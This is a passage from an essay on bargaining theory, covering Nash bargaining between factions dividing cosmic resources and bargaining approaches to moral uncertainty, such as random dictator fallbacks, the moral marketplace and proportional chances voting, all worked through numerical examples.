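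Dropping the weights also has a drawback, because a party can then increase its share by splitting in two. Suppose the larger party splits into two organisations with the same aims, each with a 40 percent chance of winning. Each is equally satisfied if the other wins, so the lottery is still worth 0.8 to each. But the plain product now includes their gain twice, which raises their joint share from 82 to about 87 percent. Weights would prevent this. They also give proportional shares when a fight would destroy part of the prize, so counting the chances of winning in both the weights and the lottery doesn't always favour the larger party unduly.

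When both parties have square-root utility, maximizing the unweighted product of their gains over the lottery also gives nearly proportional shares at other odds. The larger party gets 61 percent of the resources at odds of 60 to 40, and 96 percent at 95 to 5.

The shares differ much more from the odds when the parties' utility functions have different shapes. With the lottery as the fallback and no weights, the larger party gets 89 percent if its utility is linear and the smaller party's is square-root, but 72 percent if the shapes are swapped. With a zero fallback and weights, it gets 89 percent in the first case and 67 percent in the second. Tomasik uses the frontier and odds of the first case for a race that the ecologists would probably win against the welfarists.

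A different bargaining rule would change the answer again. Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, study a rule that gives each party its value from an equal-chance lottery, then raises both parties' utility by the same amount. If we adapt the rule to 80-20 odds and return to square-root utility for both parties, each gains about 0.14 in utility over the lottery, and the larger party's share is 88 percent.

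Square-root utility can arise without a dislike of gambling. In one of Garfinkel and Skaperdas's models, two risk-neutral countries, each with its own workers, fight over land. The winner has more land than its workers can use well, and the loser's workers have none. If output is the square root of land times labour, and each country has one unit of labour, the arithmetic is the same as in the table.

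### Parties that want different resources

So far, the parties have competed for a single resource. Tomasik describes a race between one faction that wants to run simulations of flourishing lives and another that wants to make paperclips. The simulators mainly need stars for energy, and the paperclip makers mainly need planets that contain iron and carbon. If both are neutral towards risk, we can treat each faction as if it already owned a share of everything equal to its chance of winning, and the two can then trade.

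Suppose there are 100 stars and 100 planets. The simulators value a star at 3 and a planet at 1, and the paperclip makers value a planet at 3 and a star at 1. With even odds, the lottery and an even split of both resources are each worth 200 to each faction. If the simulators take all the stars and the paperclip makers take all the planets, each faction gets 300.

If the simulators have an 80 percent chance of winning, they will agree only if they also get some planets. The two ways of using the odds then lead to very different deals.

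| Arrangement | Value to simulators | Value to paperclip makers |
|---|---|---|
| The lottery, or an 80–20 split of both resources | 320 | 80 |
| Lottery fallback, no weights | 347 | 160 |
| Zero fallback, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 320 | 240 |
| Lottery fallback, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 | 363 | 112 |

In all three deals, the simulators get every star, and the factions divide the planets. With the lottery as the fallback and no weights, the paperclip makers keep 53 planets and both factions gain. With a zero fallback and weights, the paperclip makers keep 80 planets and get the entire gain from trade. The choice between these methods made a difference of only 2 percentage points when both parties had square-root utility, but here it determines whether the stronger faction gains anything.

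Trade can also favour a faction because of what it can make. In another of Tomasik's examples, the staple maker can fit paperclips inside its staples, but the paperclip maker can't do the reverse. Suppose each unit of resources spent on staples also yields half a unit's worth of paperclips. With odds of two to one in favour of the paperclip maker, the plain Nash solution with the lottery fallback gives the staple maker half of the resources instead of a third. The paperclip maker's payoff also rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

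Such gains are limited because no party can get more than everything it wants. A party with a probability p of winning can therefore multiply its expected value by at most 1/p. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that for two evenly matched parties with linear values, even a nearly perfect trade only doubles what each gets. A faction with a 20 percent chance of winning could increase its expected value at most fivefold, while one with an 80 percent chance could increase it by at most a quarter.

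Forethought's researchers also doubt that parties with linear values would often get close to this limit. *Convergence and Compromise* gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but disagree about which deity. Their values look alike, but they have less to trade with each other than either has with Claudia, who cares about the environment. If the simulators and the paperclip makers both needed mostly stars, they would be like Annie and Bob, and a proportional split would be about the best they could do.

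The gains can be far larger if there is also something that all the parties value. In Forethought's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each person values simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as a shared good, such as a civilisation of happy people, and places almost no value on simulations of anyone else. If they all switch to the shared good, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, which is a thousand times better for them than filling one galaxy with simulations of themselves.

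A lottery for all million galaxies leads to the same comparison. A one-in-a-million chance of filling them all with simulations of oneself is worth as much as the certainty of filling one, so everyone would value the shared good a thousand times more. Proportional shares depend on the assumption that each party cares only about its own share. If the parties divided the galaxies on that assumption here, they would miss nearly all of the possible value.

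### Parties that are easily satisfied

Some parties need only a small share of the resources. Forethought imagines a majority with common-sense values that turns the Milky Way into its utopia and leaves all the other reachable galaxies to a small group of utilitarians. Both get almost everything they want, although their shares of the galaxies aren't proportional to their power.

Suppose one party has linear values and an 80 percent chance of winning. The other has a 20 percent chance and can use only 1 percent of the resource. Its utility rises linearly from 0 to 1 as its share rises to that 1 percent. If the second party would leave the rest unused after winning, the fallback is (0.8, 0.2), and the plain Nash solution gives that party its full 1 percent and the first party 99 percent.

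But the smaller party doesn't mind what happens to the rest, so after a victory it might give the other 99 percent to its rival. The larger party's fallback then rises to 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.998. It would now give up no more than 0.2 percent of the resource, which is worth only 0.2 to the smaller party, the same as the lottery. The smaller party therefore loses all of its gain from the deal because it would be generous if it won. This is the problem of ties from the construction of the lottery, and here it determines whether the smaller party gets full satisfaction or one fifth of it.

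### Increasing returns

Some agents might value the second half of the universe more than the first. Tomasik describes one that wants to build a single happy brain and believes the brain's value grows with the square of its size. If M is all the matter available, half of it would be worth M²/4 to this agent, while an even chance of getting everything would be worth M²/2. The agent therefore prefers the gamble to an even split.

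An agent whose utility is the square of its share accepts a sure share only if that square is at least p, its probability of winning. At even odds, it needs about 71 percent of the resource. Two such agents would together need 141 percent, and one such agent and a rival with linear utility would need 121 percent, so no sure division could satisfy both agents in either case. A deal is possible if the rival has square-root utility, because that rival would accept 25 percent, leaving about 4 percent of the resource to bargain over.

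Tomasik thinks that agents with increasing returns are rare. Fearon assumes that states don't have a similar attitude, and compares a leader who likes such risks to a compulsive gambler. Human politics offers some support for that assumption, but it is less clear that the assumption would hold for every value system that might compete for the long-term future.

Even two agents with increasing returns could avoid a destructive war by agreeing to hold the lottery without fighting. For any split of the resource, some lottery for all of it is better for both. For example, if half the resource is worth only a quarter of the maximum to each agent, both would prefer a coin toss for everything, which is worth half the maximum on average.

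## Bargaining between moral theories with a random dictator as the fallback

Moral theories, unlike real factions, have no resources, plans or expectations about what will happen if negotiations fail, so anyone who treats moral uncertainty as a bargain has to supply these. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt did so in a 2019 draft, which they revised and published in 2024. Kaczmarek and colleagues know of no earlier discussion of bargaining approaches by philosophers.

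### The model

Each theory's utility function measures how strongly the theory recommends each option, and the options include every lottery over the basic ones. Under the model, the person should choose the option with the largest weighted Nash product, where the weights are their credences in the theories.

Because the utilities have to cover gambles, the model leaves out theories that treat risk in some other way, such as judging a gamble only by its worst possible outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find this awkward, since a person may well have some credence in such a theory. The restriction matters particularly for the lottery, because a theory's ranking of the options is enough to set up the lottery but doesn't determine whether a compromise is better than a one-in-three chance of the theory's top option.

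No fact settles what the theories would do without a deal, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't choose between the anti-utopia point, the random dictator point and an outside default, such as doing nothing or doing whatever is best on non-moral grounds. This leaves someone who already knows which advice they want free to look for a fallback that produces it. Kaczmarek and colleagues instead derive their fallback from an analogy with property rights in a market.

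Bostrom's moral parliament offers a less arbitrary reason for choosing the random dictator point. His delegates believe that an option's chance of adoption equals its share of the votes. If they make no trades, each votes for their own theory's favourite option, so they expect the random dictator point. One participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, a 2014 discussion on the forum LessWrong, could not see how to justify any other fallback. Another suggested using the conduct of a typical person, who is kind to their family, cheats a little on their taxes and doesn't murder anyone.

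The same discussion gave arguments for and against also using credences as bargaining weights. Since credences already set the odds of the lottery, it seems fair to let the theories bargain from there as equals. On the other hand, a theory with 75 percent credence has 75 of the 100 delegates. If each delegate counts as a separate party, that theory's gain appears 75 times in the Nash product, which weights it by credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt always use the weights, so their model counts credence twice when the fallback is a random dictator.

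### A compromise between two extremes

Suppose again that the first theory's top-ranked option is worth (1, 0), the second theory's is worth (0, 1) and a compromise is worth (0.7, 0.7). With equal credences, the random dictator point is (0.5, 0.5). The compromise gives each theory a gain of 0.2 over that point, so it is the bargaining outcome.

If credence in the first theory rises to 0.75, the fallback moves to (0.75, 0.25). The compromise alone is now unacceptable to the first theory, because 0.7 is less than 0.75. It can still be part of a deal. Let t be the probability of carrying out the first theory's favourite, with the compromise carried out otherwise. The first theory's gain over the fallback is then 0.3t − 0.05, and the second theory's is 0.45 − 0.7t. The weighted product is largest where

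0.75 × 0.3 / (0.3t − 0.05) = 0.25 × 0.7 / (0.45 − 0.7t),

which gives t = 11/21. The person should therefore take the first theory's favourite with a probability of about 52 percent and the compromise with a probability of about 48 percent. Other versions of the model give the second theory more.

| Fallback | Weights | Chance of first theory's favourite | Chance of compromise | Value to first theory | Value to second theory |
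|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-utopia point | Credences | 17% | 83% | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Random dictator point | None | 40% | 60% | 0.82 | 0.42 |
| Random dictator point | Credences | 52% | 48% | 0.86 | 0.33 |

In the first row, the likelier theory gets exactly what the lottery would have given it, and the other theory gets all the benefit of the compromise. In the last row, the likelier theory gets most of the benefit. With this fallback and these weights, the compromise wins outright only if credence in the first theory is between about 0.44 and 0.56, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 when the anti-utopia point is the fallback.

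The random dictator point also gives influence to extreme options that the person would never choose. In the earlier case of equal credences, the compromise wins. If the first theory's favourite becomes unavailable, the compromise is the best remaining option by that theory's standards, so the fallback becomes an even chance of the compromise or the second theory's favourite, worth (0.35, 0.85). No deal improves on this lottery for both theories. Losing an option that the person was not going to take therefore lowers the first theory's utility from 0.7 to 0.35.

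This doesn't strictly violate Nash's independence axiom, which assumes a fixed fallback. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule also responds to the most each party could get, but that is easier to accept in wage talks than when one person is deciding what to do.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt require only a weaker condition, that adding or removing an option that is worse for every theory should change nothing. The random dictator point satisfies this condition, which is why the rat experiments didn't affect the grant-maker's fallback. With equal credences and that fallback of (15, 5), the solution gives the disease programme a seven-in-nine chance of funding and the vegan leaflets a two-in-nine chance. The cash transfers, which won with one version of the anti-utopia point, have no chance of funding.

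### Small credences and enormous stakes

The leading rival to bargaining is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. The person multiplies each theory's rating of an option by their credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total. This method can lead to what philosophers call fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence determines the choice because the stakes are high enough by that theory's standards.

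Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects can't suffer. But about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, so even a small chance that she is wrong makes helping them outweigh every other cause. She therefore devotes almost all her time and money to a project she believes is almost certainly worthless. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who has very little faith in a religion but gives to a charity that claims to save souls from hell, because saving one soul would matter astronomically more than saving one life.

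The Nash solution blocks the simplest route to this result, since multiplying all of a theory's utilities by a million doesn't change which option wins. It is still possible for an unlikely theory to get its way. Suppose there are two basic options, a₁ and a₂. The likely theory, with credence p₁, favours a₁, and the unlikely theory, with credence p₂, favours a₂. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a₂ wins outright if

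p₂ / p₁ > [(u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)) / (u₁(a₂) − u₁(d))] × [(u₂(a₂) − u₂(d)) / (u₂(a₂) − u₂(a₁))].

The first fraction on the right is the likely theory's loss from giving up its favourite option, divided by its remaining gain over the fallback. If the fallback is very bad by the likely theory's standards, this fraction is tiny, so even a very small credence in the other theory can exceed the right-hand side.

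An outside default can produce fanaticism. For example, suppose one theory has a credence of 99 percent and another has 1 percent. Option a₁ is worth (1, 0) on the two theories, and a₂ is worth (0, 1). The fallback is doing nothing, which is worth −200 on the likely theory and 0 on the unlikely one. The left-hand side is 1/99 and the right-hand side is 1/200, so the option favoured by the 1 percent theory wins outright.

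With two options, the random dictator point cannot do this. The inequality applies only if the likely theory prefers a₂ to the fallback. But the random dictator point includes a chance p₁ of a₁, the likely theory's favourite, so

u₁(a₂) − u₁(d) = −p₁ × (u₁(a₁) − u₁(a₂)),

which is negative. The likely theory would veto a₂ whatever the credences are. (If we put this value into the inequality anyway, the right-hand side comes to −1 and the condition appears to hold at every credence. That is a sign that the formula doesn't apply.) The fallback already lies on the straight line between the two options, so it is also the solution, and a theory with 1 percent credence gets a 1 percent chance of its favourite.

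The same calculation leaves out stakes we might want to count. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone with 60 percent credence that eating meat is fine and 40 percent credence that it is as bad as cannibalism. This person only slightly prefers the taste of meat. Abstaining seems sensible, but the random dictator point gives a 60 percent chance of eating the meat, and that chance would be the same if meat-eating were only a minor fault under the second theory. With only two options, the model has no third option against which to measure the size of the difference.

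Adding a third option makes stakes matter again, and it can also bring back fanaticism. Suppose a minister has 99 percent credence in ordinary morality and 1 percent in a theory on which only insects matter. The minister can choose a health programme, a costly ban on pesticides or the end of all farming.

| Option | Value under ordinary morality | Value under the insect theory |
|---|---|---|
| Health programme | 1 | 0 |
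| Ban on pesticides | −5 | 0.9 |
| End of all farming | −1,000 | 1 |

The random dictator point includes a 1 percent chance of ending all farming, so it is worth about −9 under ordinary morality, which makes the pesticide ban look good by comparison. Without weights, the Nash solution gives the ban an 84 percent chance. Using the credences as weights cuts this to about 3 percent. But if ending all farming were worth −100,000 under ordinary morality, the ban would be certain even with the weights.

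The insect theory gets this influence because its favourite option is a disaster by the likely theory's standards, however much or little is at stake for insects. The minister would also be making a concession to avoid a lottery that nobody is going to hold. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness, with the numbers in the table as a common scale, would choose the health programme. So the random dictator point reliably protects against fanaticism when there are two options, but at most partially when there are three.

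### Dividing a budget or tossing a coin for it

Many donors who are torn between causes want to give something to each. In Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example, James has some credence in a theory on which fighting poverty is far more valuable than helping animals, and some in a theory on which the reverse is true. If value is linear in spending on both theories, he maximizes expected choiceworthiness only by putting everything into one cause, unless the two are exactly tied. Bargaining from the random dictator point allows him to divide the money in proportion to his credences, and so does bargaining from the anti-utopia point (by Proposition 1).

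But under the model, it would be just as good for James to toss a weighted coin and give the whole budget to the winner. Both plans have the same expected utility under each theory, and the Nash product depends only on expected utilities. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would generally be just as happy with the coin. They conclude that the model gives the intuitive answer for the wrong reason.

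Their diagnosis is that the Nash product is cautious about only one of two kinds of risk. If p is the credence in the first theory, maximizing the weighted product is the same as maximizing

p × log(u₁ − d₁) + (1 − p) × log(u₂ − d₂).

The logarithm rises more and more slowly, so the model gives low scores to options that leave one theory with very little. But it applies the logarithm only after averaging over ordinary chance events, so how much a coin toss might swing the actual outcome does not affect the scores if the averages stay the same.

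They illustrate this with two acts and two equally likely states of the world. Under the two theories, the first act is worth (2, 1) in one state and (1, 2) in the other, so it averages 1.5 under each. The second act is worth (2, 1) in both states. With equal credences and a fallback of (0, 0), the weighted products are 1.5 and about 1.41, so the first act is chosen.

With the random dictator point as the fallback, the preference for the first act disappears. The second act ranks highest on the first theory and the first act ranks highest on the second, so the fallback is worth (1.75, 1.25). No mixture of the acts is better for both theories, and the solution is an even chance of each. Bargaining from the random dictator point therefore cannot produce caution of either kind when there are only two basic options.

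In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd discusses a banker with 60 percent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 percent in one that favours future generations. If value is linear in money under both theories, Lloyd agrees that the random dictator fallback permits any lottery that gives health an expected 60 percent of the money, but isn't sure that this is implausible.

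One could also defend the coin by imagining that everyone in James's position tosses one, since across a large population the tosses would divide the money in nearly the right proportions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem, and that we should first settle what one person ought to do.

The indifference comes from assuming that each theory values a 60 percent chance of the whole budget exactly as much as 60 percent of the budget. If so, it is hard to see why a compromise between the theories should favor either option. A donor who is not indifferent may hold theories with diminishing returns. Suppose the banker's health theory values money by its square root, while the other theory is still linear. The weighted coin toss is then worth the same to the health theory as a guaranteed 36 percent of the budget. The weighted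 Nash solution, with the random dictator as the fallback, gives about half the money to health. The banker now has a reason to divide the money, but the division no longer matches the credences.

### One bargain or several

The result also depends on how many decisions the theories bargain over at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny faces two unrelated choices. She can either kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She splits her credence evenly between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

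Under utilitarianism, it is slightly better to kill the one, but directing the money to reducing extinction risk matters far more. Under common-sense morality, it is slightly better to spend the money on helping the homeless, and much worse to kill the one than not to. Each pair in the table lists the value under utilitarianism first and the value under common-sense morality second.

| | Kill one | Let two die |
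|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | (10, −10) | (9, 9) |
| Support homeless people | (−9, −9) | (−10, 10) |

If Jenny treats the choices separately, each has two options and there is nothing to trade. The random dictator point is the solution to both, so she tosses one coin to decide whether to kill and another to decide where the money goes. All four combinations are equally likely, and their average value is 0 under each theory.

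If Jenny treats both decisions as a single choice among four combinations, the theories' favourites are worth (10, −10) and (−10, 10), and the fallback is again (0, 0). But she can now let the two die and give the money to reduce extinction risk, a combination worth 9 under each theory. It wins outright for any credence in utilitarianism between about 0.2 and 0.8.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In principle, the fullest description of Jenny's situation is a choice between plans for the rest of her life that cover everything that might happen. Nobody can work with such a description, and any smaller one seems arbitrary. A usable method should therefore give much the same advice however we group the decisions, but the Nash approach doesn't.

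Kaczmarek and colleagues think there is a principled way to group them. On their view, which they call decisionism, a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide about the killing and the donation together, so she should compare all four combinations, and the model gives what they consider the right answer. She can't decide now on a plan for her whole life, because no human mind could hold one, so decisionism also rules out the unmanageable description.

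This works for Jenny because she faces both choices at once. It works less well if she learns about the donation a week after deciding whether to kill, because she would have tossed the first coin with nothing to trade, and half the time she would have killed someone for a slight gain by utilitarian standards. The advice also depends on how complicated a plan a person can keep in mind, so two people with the same credences and the same choices ahead of them could get different advice. Decisionism specifies which bargain to model at a given moment, but a series of such bargains can still miss trades that one larger bargain would have included.

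More of these trades would be possible if, as suggested in the LessWrong discussion, the theories negotiated before anyone knew which decisions would come up and agreed on a rule for all of them. Utilitarianism could then concede on killing in exchange for more influence over donations, even if the two decisions were years apart. But this requires estimating how likely each future decision is, which brings back much of the difficulty of planning a whole life.

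### Comparison with maximizing expected choiceworthiness

If we can treat the numbers in Jenny's table as being on a common scale, maximizing expected choiceworthiness has no problem of small worlds. Letting the two die instead of killing one loses 1 unit under utilitarianism and gains 19 under common-sense morality, for an average gain of 9. Giving the money to reduce extinction risk gains 19 under utilitarianism and loses 1 under common-sense morality, which also averages 9. The recommendations are therefore the same whether Jenny considers the choices together or separately.

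The bargaining approach often gives the same answer as maximizing expected choiceworthiness when there is a strong compromise. Lloyd gives an example with credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in two theories and three options worth (10, −10), (9, 9) and (−10, 10). Following the more probable theory would mean choosing the first option, which is terrible under a theory that is almost as likely to be true. The expected choiceworthiness of the three options is 0.2, 9 and −0.2, so the middle option is best by that measure. With a random dictator, the fallback is (0.2, −0.2), and the Nash solution is also the middle option.

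The difficulty is putting moral theories on a common scale. Kaczmarek and colleagues ask how we could compare a theory that consists only of permissions and prohibitions with one that only ranks outcomes by how much happiness they contain. They also question the analogy between moral uncertainty and ordinary uncertainty, where the standard advice is to maximize expected value. In their view, a person torn between moral theories should look for the best compromise rather than the best gamble.

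Defenders of expected choiceworthiness can put theories on a common scale by rescaling each one's utilities to the same range across the available options. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt regard this version as the closest competitor to bargaining, and it shares some of bargaining's weaknesses. In the grant-maker's case, with equal credences, the cash transfers win if we equalize the ranges over all four applications, but the disease programme wins if we leave out the rat experiments. The Nash solution changed in the same way between the two versions of the anti-utopia point.

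Equalizing the ranges also brings back the problem of small worlds, as Kaczmarek and colleagues point out. If Jenny equalizes them separately for each of her choices, every difference between two options becomes equally large under both theories, so each choice is a tie. Anyone who rejects bargaining because of small worlds therefore has to accept that theories can be compared in a way that doesn't depend on the options at hand, which many philosophers think is impossible.

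Maximizing expected choiceworthiness and Nash bargaining can lead to very different donations. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a tool that divides a charitable budget among projects on behalf of a parliament of moral worldviews. In one test, its researchers based the parliament on a survey of people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness put the money into shrimp welfare and AI projects, while Nash bargaining spread it widely. However, each worldview can spend its own share of the budget if bargaining fails. This fallback favours diversification from the start, so the test provides little evidence about bargaining with a lottery as the fallback.

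The tool also remained sensitive to stakes when it used bargaining. When the researchers assumed ten times the scale for a campaign to raise awareness of threats to humanity's survival, both methods switched to favouring it.

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. Their two reasons were the indifference between dividing a budget and tossing a coin for it, and the problem of small worlds. They thought the best argument for bargaining was its resistance to fanaticism, though they weren't sure that fanaticism is a mistake. In the abstract of a later working paper, they still called maximizing expected choiceworthiness superior. By the published version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, they had become more favourable to bargaining. They wrote that it was not obviously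 superior, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

Choosing another fallback from their list wouldn't remove either of their objections. With the anti-utopia point as the fallback, the coin and the divided budget are still equally good, and Jenny still tosses coins when she takes her decisions one at a time. The choice of fallback matters more for fanaticism. There, the random dictator point does better than some outside defaults, but it gives too much influence to an unlikely theory whose favourite option is a catastrophe by every other theory's standards.

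## Lottery tickets, divided budgets and chance voting

Suppose someone has 10 percent credence in the philosopher Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries should give most of their wealth to those in need, and 90 percent in everyday morality, which lets them keep it. Before any bargaining starts, Singer's view could have a 10 percent chance of deciding everything, in which case the person would give away nearly all their savings. It could instead control 10 percent of the savings, all of which would go to charity. Or it could have 10 percent of the votes in an imaginary parliament, which would achieve nothing under majority rule.

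The first of these can be used without bargaining. *Sortition Model of Moral Uncertainty*, an online post, suggests drawing a theory at random, with its credence as its chance, and following it until the next draw, perhaps a day later. This is easy and doesn't require comparing value between theories. But someone who keeps changing theories can do badly by the standards of all of them. One reader of the post compared it to choosing between two envelopes, one containing $10 and the other fake money. You are 55 percent confident that the first holds the $10, and you have 100 chances to switch for $1 each. If you draw lots each time, you will switch almost half the time and pay about $50 for a chance at $10.

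The draw also takes no account of how much is at stake, and neither does a simple division. Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, imagines a diner who has 40 percent credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60 percent that it is permissible. The diner would rather have meat than salad. A plate that is 60 percent meat is a poor compromise, because it is still much worse than salad if eating meat is wrong and barely better than salad if it is permissible. A 60 percent chance of meat is no improvement. Plant thinks the two sides should make a deal in which the diner eats the salad and the permissive side gets something in return later. The lottery or division would then apply only if the two sides failed to agree.

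### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues build their moral marketplace theory on the divided budget. Each theory's representative owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make contracts with each other. They spend separately unless a contract would be better for both. No such contract is available in Jane's case of deworming pills and soup kitchens, so she divides her fortune in proportion to her credences.

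If both parties prefer some contracts to the fallback, they sign the one with the highest Nash product. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the unweighted product, so credences affect the choice only through the fallback.

Their main example of a successful contract has Jane torn equally between total utilitarianism, on which more happy people make the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people harms them. She can pay for a fertility programme, a contraception programme or nets that protect children from malaria. If f, c and m are the fractions of her money that go to each, the values under the two theories are

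u₁ = 10f − 10c + 3m and u₂ = −10f + 10c + 3m.

Whatever the other representative does, each does best by its own standards if it spends its half on its favourite programme. The two programmes then cancel out, and Jane might as well have burned the money. This fallback is worth 0 to both, so the Nash solution maximizes u₁ × u₂, which simplifies to

9m² − 100(f − c)².

This is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets, which are worth 3 under each theory although neither ranks them first.

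The nets get the whole budget only if Jane's credence in total utilitarianism is between about 45 and 55 percent. If it is 80 percent, separate spending is worth 6 under that theory and −6 under anti-natalism. The utilitarian representative would refuse to put the whole budget into nets, because that would be worth only 3 under its theory. The Nash solution is then to spend about 44 percent on nets and 56 percent on fertility.

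Plant suggests that very unequal shares could prevent a deal altogether. If one side has £1,000 and the other £1, the richer side might prefer to spend all its money on its own cause and let the other side undo a tiny part of the work. That is a good reason to reject a deal that puts all the money into the compromise, but both sides would still gain from a smaller deal. Each could move £1 from its own programme to the nets, since those two pounds would otherwise have cancelled out.

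Sometimes a representative doesn't care whether a deal happens. In the example with Singer's view, everyday morality's representative is equally happy to give its 90 percent of the person's savings to charity or to spend it on a car. Kaczmarek and colleagues count both choices as appropriate, and see this as a good compromise between a demanding theory and a relaxed one. The person may therefore give a tenth of their savings or all of them. This avoids having to break the tie, but it leaves the person without advice about most of the money.

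### When a divided budget and a lottery differ

In the fertility case, a divided budget and a lottery for the whole budget have the same expected value as fallbacks. With equal credences, the lottery gives an even chance of (10, −10) or (−10, 10), which averages (0, 0), the same as dividing the money. With credences of 80 and 20 percent, both fallbacks are worth (6, −6). The two have the same expected value whenever every theory's utility is linear in the amounts spent on each programme.

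The lottery and the divided budget differ in value if the theories are risk-averse. Suppose that, under each theory, a population change in the wrong direction is twice as bad as an equal change in the right direction is good, and that Jane's credence in total utilitarianism is 70 percent. Dividing the budget would produce a modest rise in population for certain, while the lottery could produce a large rise or a large fall, so the lottery is worth less under both theories.

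| Fallback | Value under total utilitarianism | Value under anti-natalism | Share of budget for nets after bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided budget | 4 | −8 | 69% |
| Lottery for the whole budget | 1 | −11 | 84% |

In both rows, the rest of the money goes to the fertility programme. The lottery lowers both fallbacks by 3 points, but it hurts total utilitarianism more because the choice between nets and fertility puts only 7 points at stake under that theory, compared with 23 under anti-natalism.

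In Lloyd's banker case, bargaining from a lottery also cut global health's share of the money from 60 percent to about half when the health theory was risk-averse. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory's attitude to risk should cost it money here. If the fallback is a divided budget, health keeps its 60 percent, because its representative never faces a gamble and has nothing to gain by trading.

A person can also get close to a divided budget by drawing lots many times. Lloyd suggests a separate lottery for each indivisible unit of a resource. If the banker has ten grants to give, a single lottery sends them all to one cause. With ten separate lotteries, the chance of that is less than 1 percent. With a thousand small grants, health would almost certainly get between 55 and 65 percent of them. Health's expected share is 60 percent in every case, but a cautious theory does better as the number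 of draws grows.

Dividing a budget is worse than drawing lots when partly funding a project is wasteful. If a research centre needs at least 70 percent of the banker's budget to open, neither representative can build one alone with a divided budget, but a lottery would give one of them enough money. Both representatives could then prefer the lottery, and a divided budget would poorly describe what they are entitled to.

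### Choices that cannot be divided

Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example in which dividing resources is disastrous. Floodwater threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. You can block either shaft with bricks, but you don't have time to block both fully. Singer's utilitarianism gives every animal the same moral status, while the philosopher Shelly Kagan's view gives a canary a lower status than a giraffe. You have equal credence in both views.

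| Option | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither, so that some of both survive | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both, which kills them all | 0 | 0 |

If each representative used half the bricks, all the animals would die. If that were the fallback, the credences would also have no influence, because all the animals would die however the bricks were divided.

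For choices like this, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each representative a lottery ticket instead of a share. The ticket's chance of winning equals the credence in that representative's theory, and the winner chooses what to do. Before the draw, the representatives can sign contracts about what each will do if it wins. In the mine case, the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view (the average of 10 and 20) and 7.5 on Kagan's (the average of 10 and 5). If both promise to leave the shafts alone, the result is worth 16 on Singer's view and 8 on Kagan's, so both gain, and this contract is the Nash solution.

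The tickets work like the random dictator point, so here the moral marketplace theory uses the same fallback as one of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's proposals. The representatives would agree to leave both shafts alone for certain only if your credence in Singer's view were between 40 and 60 percent. Above that range, Singer's representative would refuse because it would expect more than 16 from the lottery, and below it Kagan's representative would refuse.

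Sometimes the representatives have nothing to trade. In another of the authors' cases, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless you push a man called George, who is wearing a heavy backpack, in front of it. You have 10 percent credence in a theory that tells you to push him and 90 percent in one that forbids it. One representative only wants to raise the chance of a push and the other only wants to lower it, so they can't reach an agreement. The lottery then gives you a 10 percent chance of killing George, although you are 90 percent sure that killing him would be wrong. One of the authors finds this result plausible, and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

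They therefore offer a second version without the randomness. The representatives still bargain as though the winner of the lottery will decide. But if their contracts leave something to chance, you skip the draw and do whatever was most likely to be chosen. In this version you don't push George, and you still leave both mineshafts alone.

The drawback is that the bargain doesn't match the advice, because the representatives bargain over a lottery that never takes place. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the worry that this is ad hoc. They answer that a theory of moral uncertainty is meant to recommend a definite plan, and a lottery doesn't do that.

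That explains why they want a definite answer, but the rule can also undo the agreements that lead to it. Suppose your credence in Singer's view is 70 percent. The lottery is then worth 17 on that view and 6.5 on Kagan's. The Nash solution is a contract with a 62.5 percent chance of blocking neither shaft and a 37.5 percent chance of saving the canaries, worth 17.5 and about 6.9. Under the second version, you block neither. That is worth 16 on Singer's view, less than the lottery its representative was entitled to. The representative of Singer's view, the more probable theory, accepted the contract for the chance of saving the canaries, which the rule then removes.

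When there are two options and no deal is possible, the second version also gives everything to the side with more credence, so a theory with 49 percent credence has no more effect on what happens to George than one with 1 percent.

### Proportional chances voting

Newberry and Ord give the theories votes instead of tickets. In their version of the moral parliament, each delegate has one vote on each motion, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. They call this proportional chances voting. If the delegates make no deals, the result is the random dictator point. But before voting, they can propose new options, agree to back a compromise, or trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another. Newberry and Ord avoid the name "random dictator" because the winning ballot may have been cast for a compromise.

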